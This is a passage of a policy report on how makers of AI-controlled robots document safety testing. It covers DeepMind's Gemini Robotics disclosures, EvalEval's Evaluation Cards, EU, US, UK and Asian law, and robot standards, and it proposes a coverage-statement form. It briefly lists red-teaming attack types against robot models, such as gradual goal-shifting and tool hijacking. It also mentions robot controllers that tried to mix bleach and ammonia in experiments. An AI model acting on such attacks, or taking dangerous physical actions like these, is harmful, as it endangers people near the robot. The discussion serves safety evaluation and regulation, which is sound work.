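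The rest of the safety section is vaguer. DeepMind tracked measures such as collision rates on "specific physical embodiments", but it does not name the robots, give the rates or define a collision. The term could cover both a gripper brushing a table and one hitting a face. The integrator cannot tell whether any people or dummies were near the robots during the tests. Yet the same card gives exact figures for ordinary performance, such as success rates of 75.6 per cent on one type of robot and 53.3 per cent on another.

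DeepMind also argues that On-Device 2 avoids most of the usual risks of generated content because it outputs movements and not text. That is true of offensive writing, but the movements can still hurt someone. DeepMind therefore recommends several layers of protection. A reasoning model would judge whether a task makes sense, separate controllers would plan movements that avoid collisions, and the hardware would have its own safety mechanisms. The integrator would have to assemble all this into a system that nobody had tested as a whole.

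ER 2 is the kind of reasoning model DeepMind has in mind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one test of whether the model respects physical constraints while reasoning and another of whether it detects people nearby. According to figures Utomo copied from DeepMind's charts, ER 2 scored 97.9 per cent for following safety instructions and 93.0 per cent for detecting people within a metre. The previous model, ER 1.6, scored 47.2 and 51.1 per cent. Users of ER 1.6 could therefore see, a month before its scheduled shutdown, that it followed safety instructions less than half the time in DeepMind's test.

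A score of 93.0 per cent means about one error in 14 cases. The integrator would want to know whether the errors were missed people or false alarms, because a false alarm merely stops the robot. The number of cases matters too. If DeepMind used 100, the true rate could plausibly lie between 86 and 97 per cent. With 1,000, the range would narrow to 91 to 94 per cent.

Both tests concern the model's judgement. On physical behaviour, Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, but they do not say how many times they tried this. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls such a stop "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". A buyer could take this to mean the feature meets those standards. On an older page about Gemini Robotics 1.5, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*,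 DeepMind cautions that its feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that it has not tested its models on every make of robot. The integrator cannot easily find out whether the warning about stopping still applies to the new model.

In its terms of use, Google DeepMind forbids customers to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This ban seems to cover a robot that lifts boxes above a kneeling worker. Yet Hansen and Xu introduce ER 2 as a step towards robots that assist people in everyday environments, and a malfunctioning robot could probably damage something in most of those.

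The integrator must read several documents to learn even this much. DeepMind's ER 2 card refers readers to the launch post for the safety scores, another model's card for the known limitations, and a technical report for the newest safety tests. DeepMind also ran the tests itself. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the launch post contains no independent results.

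Still, DeepMind publishes more than its rivals. Its launch page gave success rates for 11 tasks, including 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb and 36 per cent for screwing one in. Utomo found no other developer that published absolute rates for each task, and observed that DeepMind was criticised for its low numbers while companies that released only videos had no numbers to criticise. She calls this "a bad incentive". It would apply at least as strongly to safety results, since a published collision rate is more embarrassing than a low task success rate.

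### What Evaluation Cards show about AI reporting

Reports on other kinds of AI have similar gaps. EvalEval, a coalition of AI evaluation researchers, measured these gaps in June 2026 by applying its Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

An Evaluation Card combines a description of the benchmark, a record of the test run and basic facts about the model. Software drafts the description using a language model, working from the benchmark's paper and online files. The run record comes from a shared repository and can include the score, the settings and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Facts about the model, such as its size and release date, come from public catalogues. The software then matches names across these sources, since the same model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another.

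EvalEval also traces each score to the exact test behind it. If someone claims that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the card shows which version and part of MATH was used, who compiled the result and how they scored it. The equivalent for robots would be to trace a claim like "passed safety testing" to a particular arm, task and definition of harm.

Each card then flags four things: whether an outsider could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others. EvalEval does not award grades or set a pass mark. The cards list missing settings by name for researchers and give policymakers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

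The corpus contains 101,843 results according to the paper's abstract, and 101,955 according to its main text. EvalEval grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders had supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average and developers had supplied none.

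Outsiders rarely check a score. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported on the same measure in 181 groups, and in 94 of these (52 per cent) their scores differed by more than EvalEval's 5 per cent threshold. The paper gives a much lower rate, 7.2 per cent, for all pairs that more than one party had reported, so the 52 per cent figure should not be read as the normal rate.

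The typical benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation EvalEval looks for, or three fields out of 28. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the drafting software, so the typical benchmark may score badly partly because nobody had run that software on it, even if its creators documented it well. Some settings recorded as missing could also be in a paper the software did not read. The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative because it holds the model and benchmark constant, though it also depends on what reached the repository.

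Developers alone accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the reporting on general AI safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 per cent on benchmarks for agents. DeepMind produced its robot safety scores itself. Robots seem to lag well behind chatbots in independent safety testing, because outsiders can test a chatbot over an ordinary internet connection but need a physical robot to measure a humanoid's collision rate. DeepMind also offers its vision-language-action models only to selected partners.

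EvalEval built its cards from existing records because it believes evaluators have seldom adopted new forms and checklists, which duplicate work and are tiring to complete. This is a practical objection to a coverage statement, which would be another form. But software can only collect what somebody has published. EvalEval included one optional field for developers to state whether a model or benchmark is still in use, and it was empty throughout the corpus. The platform was new, so this is weak evidence of whether developers would eventually fill it in. Readers also can't tell from a blank on a card whether the developer skipped a test or ran it and kept the result private. Only the developer can supply that information, as DeepMind did for mobile robots.

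## What do existing laws already require makers to document?

EU law requires many robot makers to test their products and keep the results, but not to list what they left untested. None of the other laws discussed here appears to require such a list. The nearest equivalent is an EU rule that a machine maker that follows only part of a technical standard must state which part.

The table gives short answers for the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

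| Law | Must the maker run tests? | Must it name what it left untested? | Who sees the record? | Which robots does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, before sale | No | Authorities and notified bodies; deployers get instructions | Some medical robots, but no longer machinery directly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, as far as needed to show that the machine is safe | No, except for parts of standards | Authorities on request; buyers get instructions and a declaration | Most industrial robots |
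| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | The public gets a summary | None directly, only some of the models that control them |
| US vehicle rules | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | No | The regulator | Road vehicles |
| US medical-device rules | Usually, before sale | No general duty | The regulator; the public often gets a summary | Surgical and other medical robots |
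| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The vehicle must pass a legal test of safe self-driving | Not in the Act itself | The government | Self-driving road vehicles |

### Testing and records under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main testing and record-keeping duties on makers of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 9 of the consolidated text requires the maker to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose.

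The maker of a robot that passes instruments to a surgeon might set a limit of one dropped instrument in 10,000 handovers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot met this limit, the maker would need about 30,000 handovers without a drop. The Act does not specify the limit, the number of trials or whether the trials must involve a real arm. It permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it.

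The maker must record all this in its technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires the documentation to include the testing procedures, the data and metrics used, and the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The maker must also describe the system's capabilities and limitations, list foreseeable unintended outcomes and explain why its metrics are appropriate.

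Nothing on that list records which tests the maker did not run. A maker that had tested only a robot's written refusals could still file complete, signed reports of those tests. A careful inspector could find the gap by comparing the foreseeable risks in the file with the test reports, and could object that reading a robot's text does not show that it performs consistently in an operating theatre. A coverage statement would move the work of finding such gaps from the inspector to the maker.

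Under Article 11, this file is for national authorities and notified bodies, not deployers. Deployers get instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the accuracy the maker tested for and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect it. Article 15 requires the instructions to declare the accuracy metrics as well as the levels. Most of the robot developers compared earlier publish less than this about safety.

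However, a maker that has never tried its robot in a crowded room may not know how it behaves there. It could warn deployers that glare interferes with the cameras, having seen this happen, but not mention crowded rooms. An authority might argue that crowding is a foreseeable circumstance, or that the instructions fail the Act's requirement to be "complete". Both arguments seem reasonable, but a form that required the maker to list untested conditions would be clearer.

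A similar difficulty affects information passed between firms. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, strengthened the duties that apply when one firm turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply documentation, give access for testing and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Google DeepMind's ban on using its robotics models for safety-critical work might exempt it from these duties, although the ban does not use the Act's "high-risk" category.

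Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm's survey of the rules for robots, notes that such models often supply a robot's perception, language or planning. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give firms that build on these models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. An integrator using GPT-6 Astra to control an arm could therefore ask OpenAI for that information, but might not get it from the developer of a VLA that only controls robot arms, since that model may not count as general-purpose.

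### How machinery left the Act's direct rules

The high-risk rules were originally going to apply directly to AI in machinery, including most industrial robots, but the Omnibus changed this. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the Omnibus's official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and its date of entry into force as 27 July 2026.

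The change works through two lists in Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in products covered by a Section A law, such as the one on medical devices. Almost none of those rules apply directly if the product comes under a Section B law, and lawmakers are meant to write equivalent requirements into that law instead. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. The rules on testing, documentation and instructions described above will therefore not apply directly to the warehouse robot.

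The Omnibus does not drop those requirements for machinery altogether, because it obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers the Commission to make. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, testing, documentation, instructions, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. EUROGIP says that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

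Article 25, which contains the obligation to pass on known limitations and failure modes, is missing from the list of rules that the Commission must reflect. An integrator building a warehouse robot could therefore have a weaker legal claim to that information than a firm building a surgical robot.

The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
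| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in Section A products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

If a maker of medical robots lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the high-risk rules, until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the robot's AI model would be a significant change.

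### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which may not be the firm that trained the model. In the warehouse example, the arm on its own would probably be "partly completed machinery", because it cannot yet perform a specific job. The integrator that turns the arm into a working robot and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the finished machine. If the warehouse company builds the robot for its own use, it is the manufacturer.

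The VLA's developer has no documentation duties under this law unless it also makes the machine or sells software that performs a safety function. The integrator must therefore assemble a safety file for a robot whose behaviour depends on a model that another firm trained and tested.

The manufacturer must begin with a risk assessment, which involves defining the robot's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifying the hazards, estimating the risks and reducing them. The robot must also meet essential safety requirements, several of which apply when a robot holds a box above a kneeling worker. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. If current technology makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, the manufacturer must come as close as it can.

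The technical documentation must include the risk assessment, the protective measures, the remaining risks and the results of tests to verify that the robot meets the requirements. The law does not prescribe a set of tests for learned behaviour. For autonomous machines, the documentation must also describe the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer tested it, but only "where appropriate" and only if sensor data controls "safety related operations". A manufacturer could argue that only the emergency stop, which relies on a laser scanner, is safety related, and that the VLA's choice of path is ordinary production. The description might then cover the scanner and leave out the VLA.

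The manufacturer keeps the file for at least ten years and shows it to authorities when they make a reasoned request. Buyers receive instructions that must cover the remaining risks and a declaration of conformity in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting the law.

If the manufacturer applied only part of a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU recognises as a way of complying with its law), that declaration must specify which part. A buyer with a copy of the standard can then work out what the manufacturer skipped, because the standard is a fixed list. A coverage statement for a learned model would need a similar list of hazards and conditions, or the buyer would have nothing to compare it with.

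Instructions for lifting machinery must also include, where appropriate, a report on the static and dynamic tests carried out by or for the manufacturer. EU machinery law therefore already provides for some test results to go to users as well as to the authorities.

### When an outsider must check the robot

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. A notified body must take part in the assessment if the machine or component is listed in Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. It must also take part for those listed in Part B, such as certain saws and presses, unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Part A includes vehicle lifts and certain cartridge-operated tools, as well as two categories for AI. These two cover safety components, and systems built into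 machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes near. If a learned model performs that function and counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer can have a notified body examine the design, approve its quality system or inspect the individual machine. When the model is built into a robot, the notified body's role covers only the self-evolving safety system.

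The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers models that stop changing after training, because the training was itself an evolution and its effects appear in use. On that reading, most machine learning used for safety in machines would need a notified body. Intertek sells testing services, so it would benefit from a wide definition.

Parts of the text support a narrower reading. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider any hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they put it on the market, and to prevent dangerous changes to settings during a "learning phase". This language fits a machine that keeps learning after sale better than one running a frozen model. If the narrower reading is right, a frozen neural network used to detect people would fall into neither AI category. It might instead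 fall under Part B, which includes devices that detect people. The manufacturer could then avoid assessment by a notified body only if suitable standards or specifications existed and it followed them in full.

Official guidance could settle the question, but the *MEG meeting minutes*, from the Commission's expert group on machinery, show that in November 2025 member states were still discussing how to set up a group to draft it.

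### A learned planner beside a conventional safety system

The most important case for robots like the one in the warehouse is a VLA combined with a conventional safety system. The VLA decides where the arm goes and how it grips the box, while a laser scanner and a safety controller slow or stop the arm when a person comes too close. This design is sensible and similar to the one Google DeepMind recommends, but on a close reading of the two laws, it also means that no independent body has to examine the VLA.

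The VLA's job is to move boxes, which is not a safety function under the Machinery Regulation, so it falls outside the two AI categories in Part A whichever meaning of "self-evolving" is correct. If nothing else about the robot puts it on the list, the manufacturer itself assesses the whole machine.

The AI Act leads to the same result in a different way. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that AI in a product is high-risk only if two conditions are met: the AI is a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Freshfields' survey describes AI built into machinery as "automatically" high-risk, but that overlooks the second condition, and the survey came out before the Omnibus moved machinery.

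The VLA may well meet the first condition. The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, and the Omnibus confirms that the definition includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety, even if its purpose is only automation. A VLA that moves a heavy box over someone's head seems to qualify, although a manufacturer could argue that the scanner prevents any danger. But the VLA fails the second condition, because the robot does not need a third-party assessment. The VLA is therefore not high-risk, so the AI requirements that the Commission must add by August 2028, which cover only high-risk systems, will not apply to it.

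No official document reviewed here confirms this reading. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) was published for consultation in May, before the Omnibus changed the law. A robot with a learned person detector as well as a VLA would be harder to classify. The detector might require a notified body's involvement, and a regulator could then argue that the whole robot needs third-party assessment, which would make the VLA high-risk too. The manufacturer would answer that the notified body's role is limited to the detector.

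The integrator must still legally assess the risks of the whole robot, including those created by the VLA, and meet the requirements on control errors and falling loads. The gap is that no independent check is required, and the AI Act's more specific requirement to test against thresholds set in advance does not apply.

For collisions, it is also reasonable to treat the VLA lightly if a scanner always stops the arm before it reaches anyone, because it then matters less why the arm was heading that way. This reasoning does not cover harms that the scanner cannot detect, such as a badly gripped box that falls after the arm has stopped. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, robot controllers tried to pour bleach and ammonia into the same cup. No limit on speed or force would have prevented that, because the movement was gentle and the danger came from what was in the bottles.

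The rules also create an awkward incentive. A manufacturer may have to pay a notified body to examine a learned model that watches for people, but it can avoid that cost if it uses a learned model only to move the arm, even though that model may be more dangerous.

### Robots outside the Machinery Regulation

The Regulation excludes some robots, including those designed for the military or police and research robots used temporarily in laboratories. It also excludes most cars and aircraft, which have their own laws. For AI safety components in aviation, which can include those in drones, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules.

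It is less certain that the Regulation covers household robots. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid such as 1X's NEO does housework and has a wireless connection, so its maker could argue that it is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. It is unclear whether that category includes a walking machine that can carry 25 kilograms.

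If the argument succeeded, the AI Act might not fill the gap. Radio equipment is in Section A, where the high-risk rules apply directly, but only if the product needs a third-party assessment. The Omnibus adds that an assessment needed solely for reasons such as radio interference does not count. A household humanoid could therefore fall outside both the high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation, even though it would operate around children and visitors who never agreed to work beside a robot.

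### Could the Commission add a coverage requirement?

The Commission could probably require a limited form of coverage statement for learned safety functions. Its new power lets it add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the rules on instructions for use and the existing rule on test reports for lifting machinery. It could require the instructions for a learned person detector to list which lighting, clothing and body positions the maker did and did not test. The Commission could defend this as carrying over the AI Act's requirement that instructions describe a system's limitations.

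The Commission must reflect the AI Act's requirements when it uses this power, but the Act contains no explicit duty to list untested areas. The power also does not extend to the separate annex that sets out the contents of the technical documentation. A manufacturer could argue that a coverage requirement was a duty the Commission had invented, not one it had transferred from the Act. Parliament or the Council could also block the delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by two months.

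More importantly, this requirement would not apply to a VLA that only plans movements, because the power is limited to high-risk AI. The Commission would first have to use an older power to add a new category to Part A, such as robots whose learned models choose movements near people. These robots would then need assessment by a notified body, which would meet the second condition for high-risk AI, so the new requirements could apply to their VLAs.

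To add a category, the Commission must find that it presents a serious inherent risk. It must also show one of four further things. For learned robots, the easiest to show would be uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods. Evidence that simulators, text tests and real robots can produce different results would support this. But the Commission must also consider data on past accidents, including figures for at least the previous four years. According to the *MEG meeting minutes*, member states were due to send data by July 2025 and must do so every five years after that. Few VLA-controlled robots were working near the public before 2025, so the early figures will contain little information about them. A member state that is worried about a missing category can raise it sooner, and the Commission must then assess it immediately.

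For medical robots and other products in Section A, the Commission could act more directly by adding an item on untested hazards and conditions to the AI Act's list of technical documentation. Article 11 lets it amend the list to keep up with technical progress, but it would have to show that authorities needed the item to assess whether a system complied with the Act.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI, and Freshfields describes oversight there as a mixture of specialist regulators and state laws. The state laws that deal most directly with safety testing cover very large AI models, whether or not they are used in robots.

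California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of those risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers.

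The summaries are public, unlike the EU's technical files. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A robot that drops a box on one worker is far below that threshold, so OpenAI could comply fully for GPT-6 Astra without reporting whether the model had ever controlled a robot arm.

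The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Google and NVIDIA, which both develop robot models, but not Figure, 1X, Physical Intelligence or Unitree. An auditor might ask a company what it left untested, but hiring one does not oblige the company to tell its customers.

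Federal vehicle rules cover self-driving cars but were written mainly for human drivers. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which specify tests for features such as brakes and airbags, and they do not need prior approval for the self-driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle regulator, requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving. Freshfields reports that the agency is proposing to amend its standards for vehicles without manual controls and has given one robotaxi maker an exemption. Unlike a crash report, a coverage statement would identify untested conditions before a failure occurs in them.

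Medical-device rules require more evidence before sale. The maker of a surgical robot normally has to send test results to the Food and Drug Administration and get its clearance or approval. The agency publishes summaries for many devices, so a hospital can often learn what kinds of tests the maker ran. The rules do not generally require the maker to list the tests it did not run, although the agency can ask for more evidence when it sees a gap.

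Warehouse robots undergo no equivalent federal review. The federal workplace safety agency has no specific standard for robots and relies on employers' general duties. A warehouse company therefore has a legal reason to ask what the robot's maker tested, but federal law defines no standard document for it to request.

### The United Kingdom and Asia

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. It must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally, and the authorisation can limit it to particular places and circumstances. If a vehicle is authorised only for motorways in daylight, the public can tell that it has no permission to drive itself through a town at night, but not whether the maker tested it there. Much of the system depends on secondary legislation, and the government has been aiming for full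 implementation in the second half of 2027.

Other British robots fall under existing law on machinery, medical devices and workplace safety. Freshfields points out that this makes the obligations harder to work out, though not necessarily lighter. British machinery rules still derive from the 2006 directive that the EU is replacing, and they require a technical file but no separate account of learned behaviour.

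China has no single AI law. According to Freshfields, it adopted a national framework of standards for embodied AI in February 2026 but did not publish it. A national committee is working on standards for safety, ethics and data security, and the city of Hangzhou is developing a system for classifying robots and related services by tier. It is unclear from this whether Chinese makers will have to document untested hazards. A draft ethics standard for humanoid robots from December 2026 involves a different kind of disclosure, which does not amount to a coverage statement.

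South Korea's and Vietnam's general AI laws took effect in 2026. Like the EU's, they place heavier duties on riskier systems. These duties include human oversight, continuing risk assessment and transparency. Freshfields expects robots in healthcare and critical infrastructure to fall into the stricter categories. A robot in an ordinary warehouse might not, and assessment remains voluntary for less risky systems.

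Vietnam also requires high-risk systems to be evaluated against its requirements, and the results go into a national AI database. Such a database could also hold coverage statements, which would let an authority compare what different makers had tested. Freshfields does not say whether buyers will be able to search Vietnam's database.

### Robot safety standards

Technical standards contain much of the detail that laws leave out. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and workspace. The standard requires risk assessment, verification that safety measures work, and information for users. The new edition also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including how to limit the force of contact.

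Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption that its machine meets the EU requirements the standard covers. ISO 10218 is strongest on properties that engineers already know how to measure and record, such as how quickly an arm stops or how hard it presses against a sensor. It helps much less in determining whether a VLA will recognise a doll, a hot pan or a bottle of bleach. A robot could therefore meet the standard in full even if its maker knew very little about the model's judgement.

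EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. Until they exist, the Omnibus allows manufacturers of high-risk AI to rely on standards recognised under the AI Act. These standards might eventually supply the fixed list that a useful coverage statement needs, but only if they cover physical hazards as well as the accuracy of a model's output.

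ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, including humanoids. It was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards commonly take about three years to develop. These robots need separate rules because the usual way to make a machine safe is to stop it and cut the power, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. The Machinery Regulation permits a monitored stop that leaves the motors powered, and it requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional risks. A humanoid's maker therefore has to show what happens after someone presses the emergency stop, including when the robot is carrying a box or standing at the top of a staircase.

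## What would a coverage statement contain?

A useful coverage statement would center on a grid with a row for each hazard class and a column for each evaluation layer. In each cell, the maker would state whether it tested that hazard at that layer, how many times, and the reason for any gap. A few more lines would cover facts that apply to every test, such as the software version and the grader's error rate. No existing template includes all of this. Choosing the rows is the hardest part, because a maker can raise its reported coverage by leaving out hazards it hasn't tested.

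### Three templates

Failure-First's coverage statement is the shortest. It includes the evaluation layer and tick-boxes for four kinds of attack that the evaluator may be unable to detect: ordinary instructions that the surroundings make dangerous, attacks that gradually shift the robot's goal during a long task, attacks that carry over from one robot body to another, and attacks that hijack the software tools a robot uses. It also includes a warning, below the tick-boxes, that the results are not evidence of safety against any ticked attack.

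The warning is helpful because it states what a reader should not conclude. The boxes are less helpful because an empty one could mean either that the evaluator can detect the attack or that it never considered the question. The template also has no space for the robot, the place or the number of trials.

F1-STD-001, the project's draft standard, lists required tests and is not a disclosure form, but some of its ten requirements would supply entries for one. According to Failure-First's summary, a firm must evaluate both the text and the action layer. It must cover at least 15 of 36 listed kinds of attack, with at least 20 scenarios for each. At least a fifth of the scenarios in each round must be new, in case the model saw the old ones in training. A firm that cites an attack success rate must disclose how accurate its grader is, and results meant for regulators need two graders from different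 providers. Other requirements cover the languages a robot accepts, individually safe steps that combine into a dangerous sequence, and safety measures that cause harm.

Although the standard is about robots and requires a hardware emergency stop, its rule on layers oddly omits the physical layer, so a firm could apparently meet that rule without running a robot.

The third template is a "deployment-evidence card" to accompany research papers, proposed by Ando, a researcher at Panasonic's centre in Singapore, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*. It lists the robot's body, the real or simulated site, the number of trials, how often people had to step in, the response delay, the update status, the fallback mode and the conditions the authors exclude. Authors may enter "not measured", but they must declare whatever they left unmeasured. Ando calls this negative reporting and argues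 that an "unmeasured dimension is not a failed dimension". He concedes that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such evidence predicts how a robot will perform in the field.

| Field | Failure-First's coverage statement | F1-STD-001, in Failure-First's summary | Ando's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | No | No | Update status |
| Operating conditions | No | Languages | Site and known exclusions |
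| Evaluation layer | Yes | Text and action | No |
| Hazard class | Four kinds of attack | At least 15 kinds of attack | No |
| Number of trials | No | At least 20 scenarios per kind | Yes |
| Simulated or real | No | No | Yes |
| Grader and its error rate | On a separate grader card | Yes | Source of the evidence, no error rate |
| Who tested | No | No | No |
| Status | Ticks for blind spots | No | "Not measured" |
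| Reason for a gap | No | No | No |

### What goes in each field

A coverage statement needs all ten fields, and several need a definition before two makers would fill them in the same way.

The status field would have four possible entries: "tested", "partly tested", "not tested" and "not applicable". "Tested" should mean that the trials covered all the operating conditions the maker declares, and "partly tested" that they covered some. "Not applicable" should mean that the hazard cannot arise on this machine. This entry is the most open to abuse, because it removes a cell from the count. EvalEval's Evaluation Cards leave a blank where a score is missing, whereas these entries would show whether the hazard was untested or not applicable.

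The reason field matters because a buyer's response depends on why a hazard went untested. The maker may have no reliable way to test for it, may consider the test too dangerous, or may not have run the test yet. A buyer could wait for a test that hasn't been run yet, but would need a barrier or a speed limit if no reliable test exists. Failure-First's template has no reason field, although its suggested wording for evaluation reports does give a reason, namely that no automated method reliably detects attacks that depend on the physical surroundings.

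A coverage statement also needs to define a trial. Otherwise, if a robot drops a box, picks it up again and delivers it, its maker could count one success. *Physical AI* recommends that testers decide before they begin how many retries and how much human help to allow, and what ends a trial. A trial that an engineer ends by pressing the stop button should presumably count as a failure, or at least be reported separately.

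The form has to separate simulated trials from real ones. The physical layer includes both, and simulated trials are much cheaper, so a maker under pressure to fill the physical column will otherwise fill it with simulations. Failure-First puts the hardware for real-robot testing at $10,000 to more than $100,000, though it does not show how it reached them. By contrast, *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated evaluation that used $3.50 of computing time.

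Naming the tester lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but someone has to check what the tester discloses. On the card for its own grader, Failure-First entered "false" for whether the grader's developer also makes any of the models under test, but noted beside the entry that DeepSeek makes both the grader and one of those models. Failure-First judged the conflict minor and may be right, but software that read only the true-or-false entry would miss it.

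### The denominator

Coverage is the number of things the maker tested divided by the number it should have tested. The maker can count the first number from its own records, but no record contains the second.

The bottom number grows quickly as operating conditions are added. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot picks six conditions that could affect safety: floor surface, lighting, box weight, shelf height, aisle width and the number of people nearby. If each has four possible values, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4,096 combinations. At ten minutes a trial, running each combination once would take about 17 working weeks and provide little evidence of how often the robot fails.

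Engineers therefore often test pairs of values. Six conditions with four values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 240 in total. Each trial sets all six conditions and so covers 15 of these combinations, which means about 20 well-chosen trials can cover all 240. They assume that most failures need only one or two unusual conditions, such as a heavy box on a high shelf. The trials can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as dim light, a wet floor and a heavy box.

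The maker could truthfully claim either 100 per cent coverage of pairs or 0.5 per cent coverage of combinations from the same 20 trials. It would therefore have to state on the form which of the two it had counted.

Neither figure includes conditions that nobody listed. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) compared robots on the same tasks with and without a mirror in the scene, partly on real machines, and found that adding a mirror can make them fail. Many warehouses have convex mirrors at blind corners. The maker's six conditions do not include mirrors, so its coverage of pairs would remain 100 per cent whether or not mirrors make the robot fail.

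It also matters whether the maker counts objects or trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many different objects the testers used, not how many trials they ran. A thousand trials with one cardboard box are good evidence about that box but poor evidence about a drum, a sack or a box with a wet base.

For hazards, at least, the coverage statement could start from the list in the risk assessment that EU law requires. If its rows had to match that assessment, a maker could not leave out a hazard it had identified. It could still overlook one, as with the mirrors, and a list of hazards in a technical standard would help prevent that.

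### A completed form

An invented maker might file the following for its warehouse robot, which fetches boxes and hands them to workers. These entries apply to the whole form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | VLA 4.1, control software 2.3, one arm on a wheeled base |
| Operating conditions | Indoor aisles, dry level floor, boxes up to 15 kg, workers present |
| Who tested | The maker's own staff |
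| Grader, text and action layers | A language model; in a check against human verdicts, it missed 8 of 50 dangerous outputs and flagged 6 of 50 harmless ones |
| Grader, physical layer | Two people watching video |

The grid has eight hazard classes and three layers. The numbers are trials.

| Hazard class | Text | Action | Physical | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a box on someone | Tested, 50 | Tested, 50 | Tested, 60 real | No gap |
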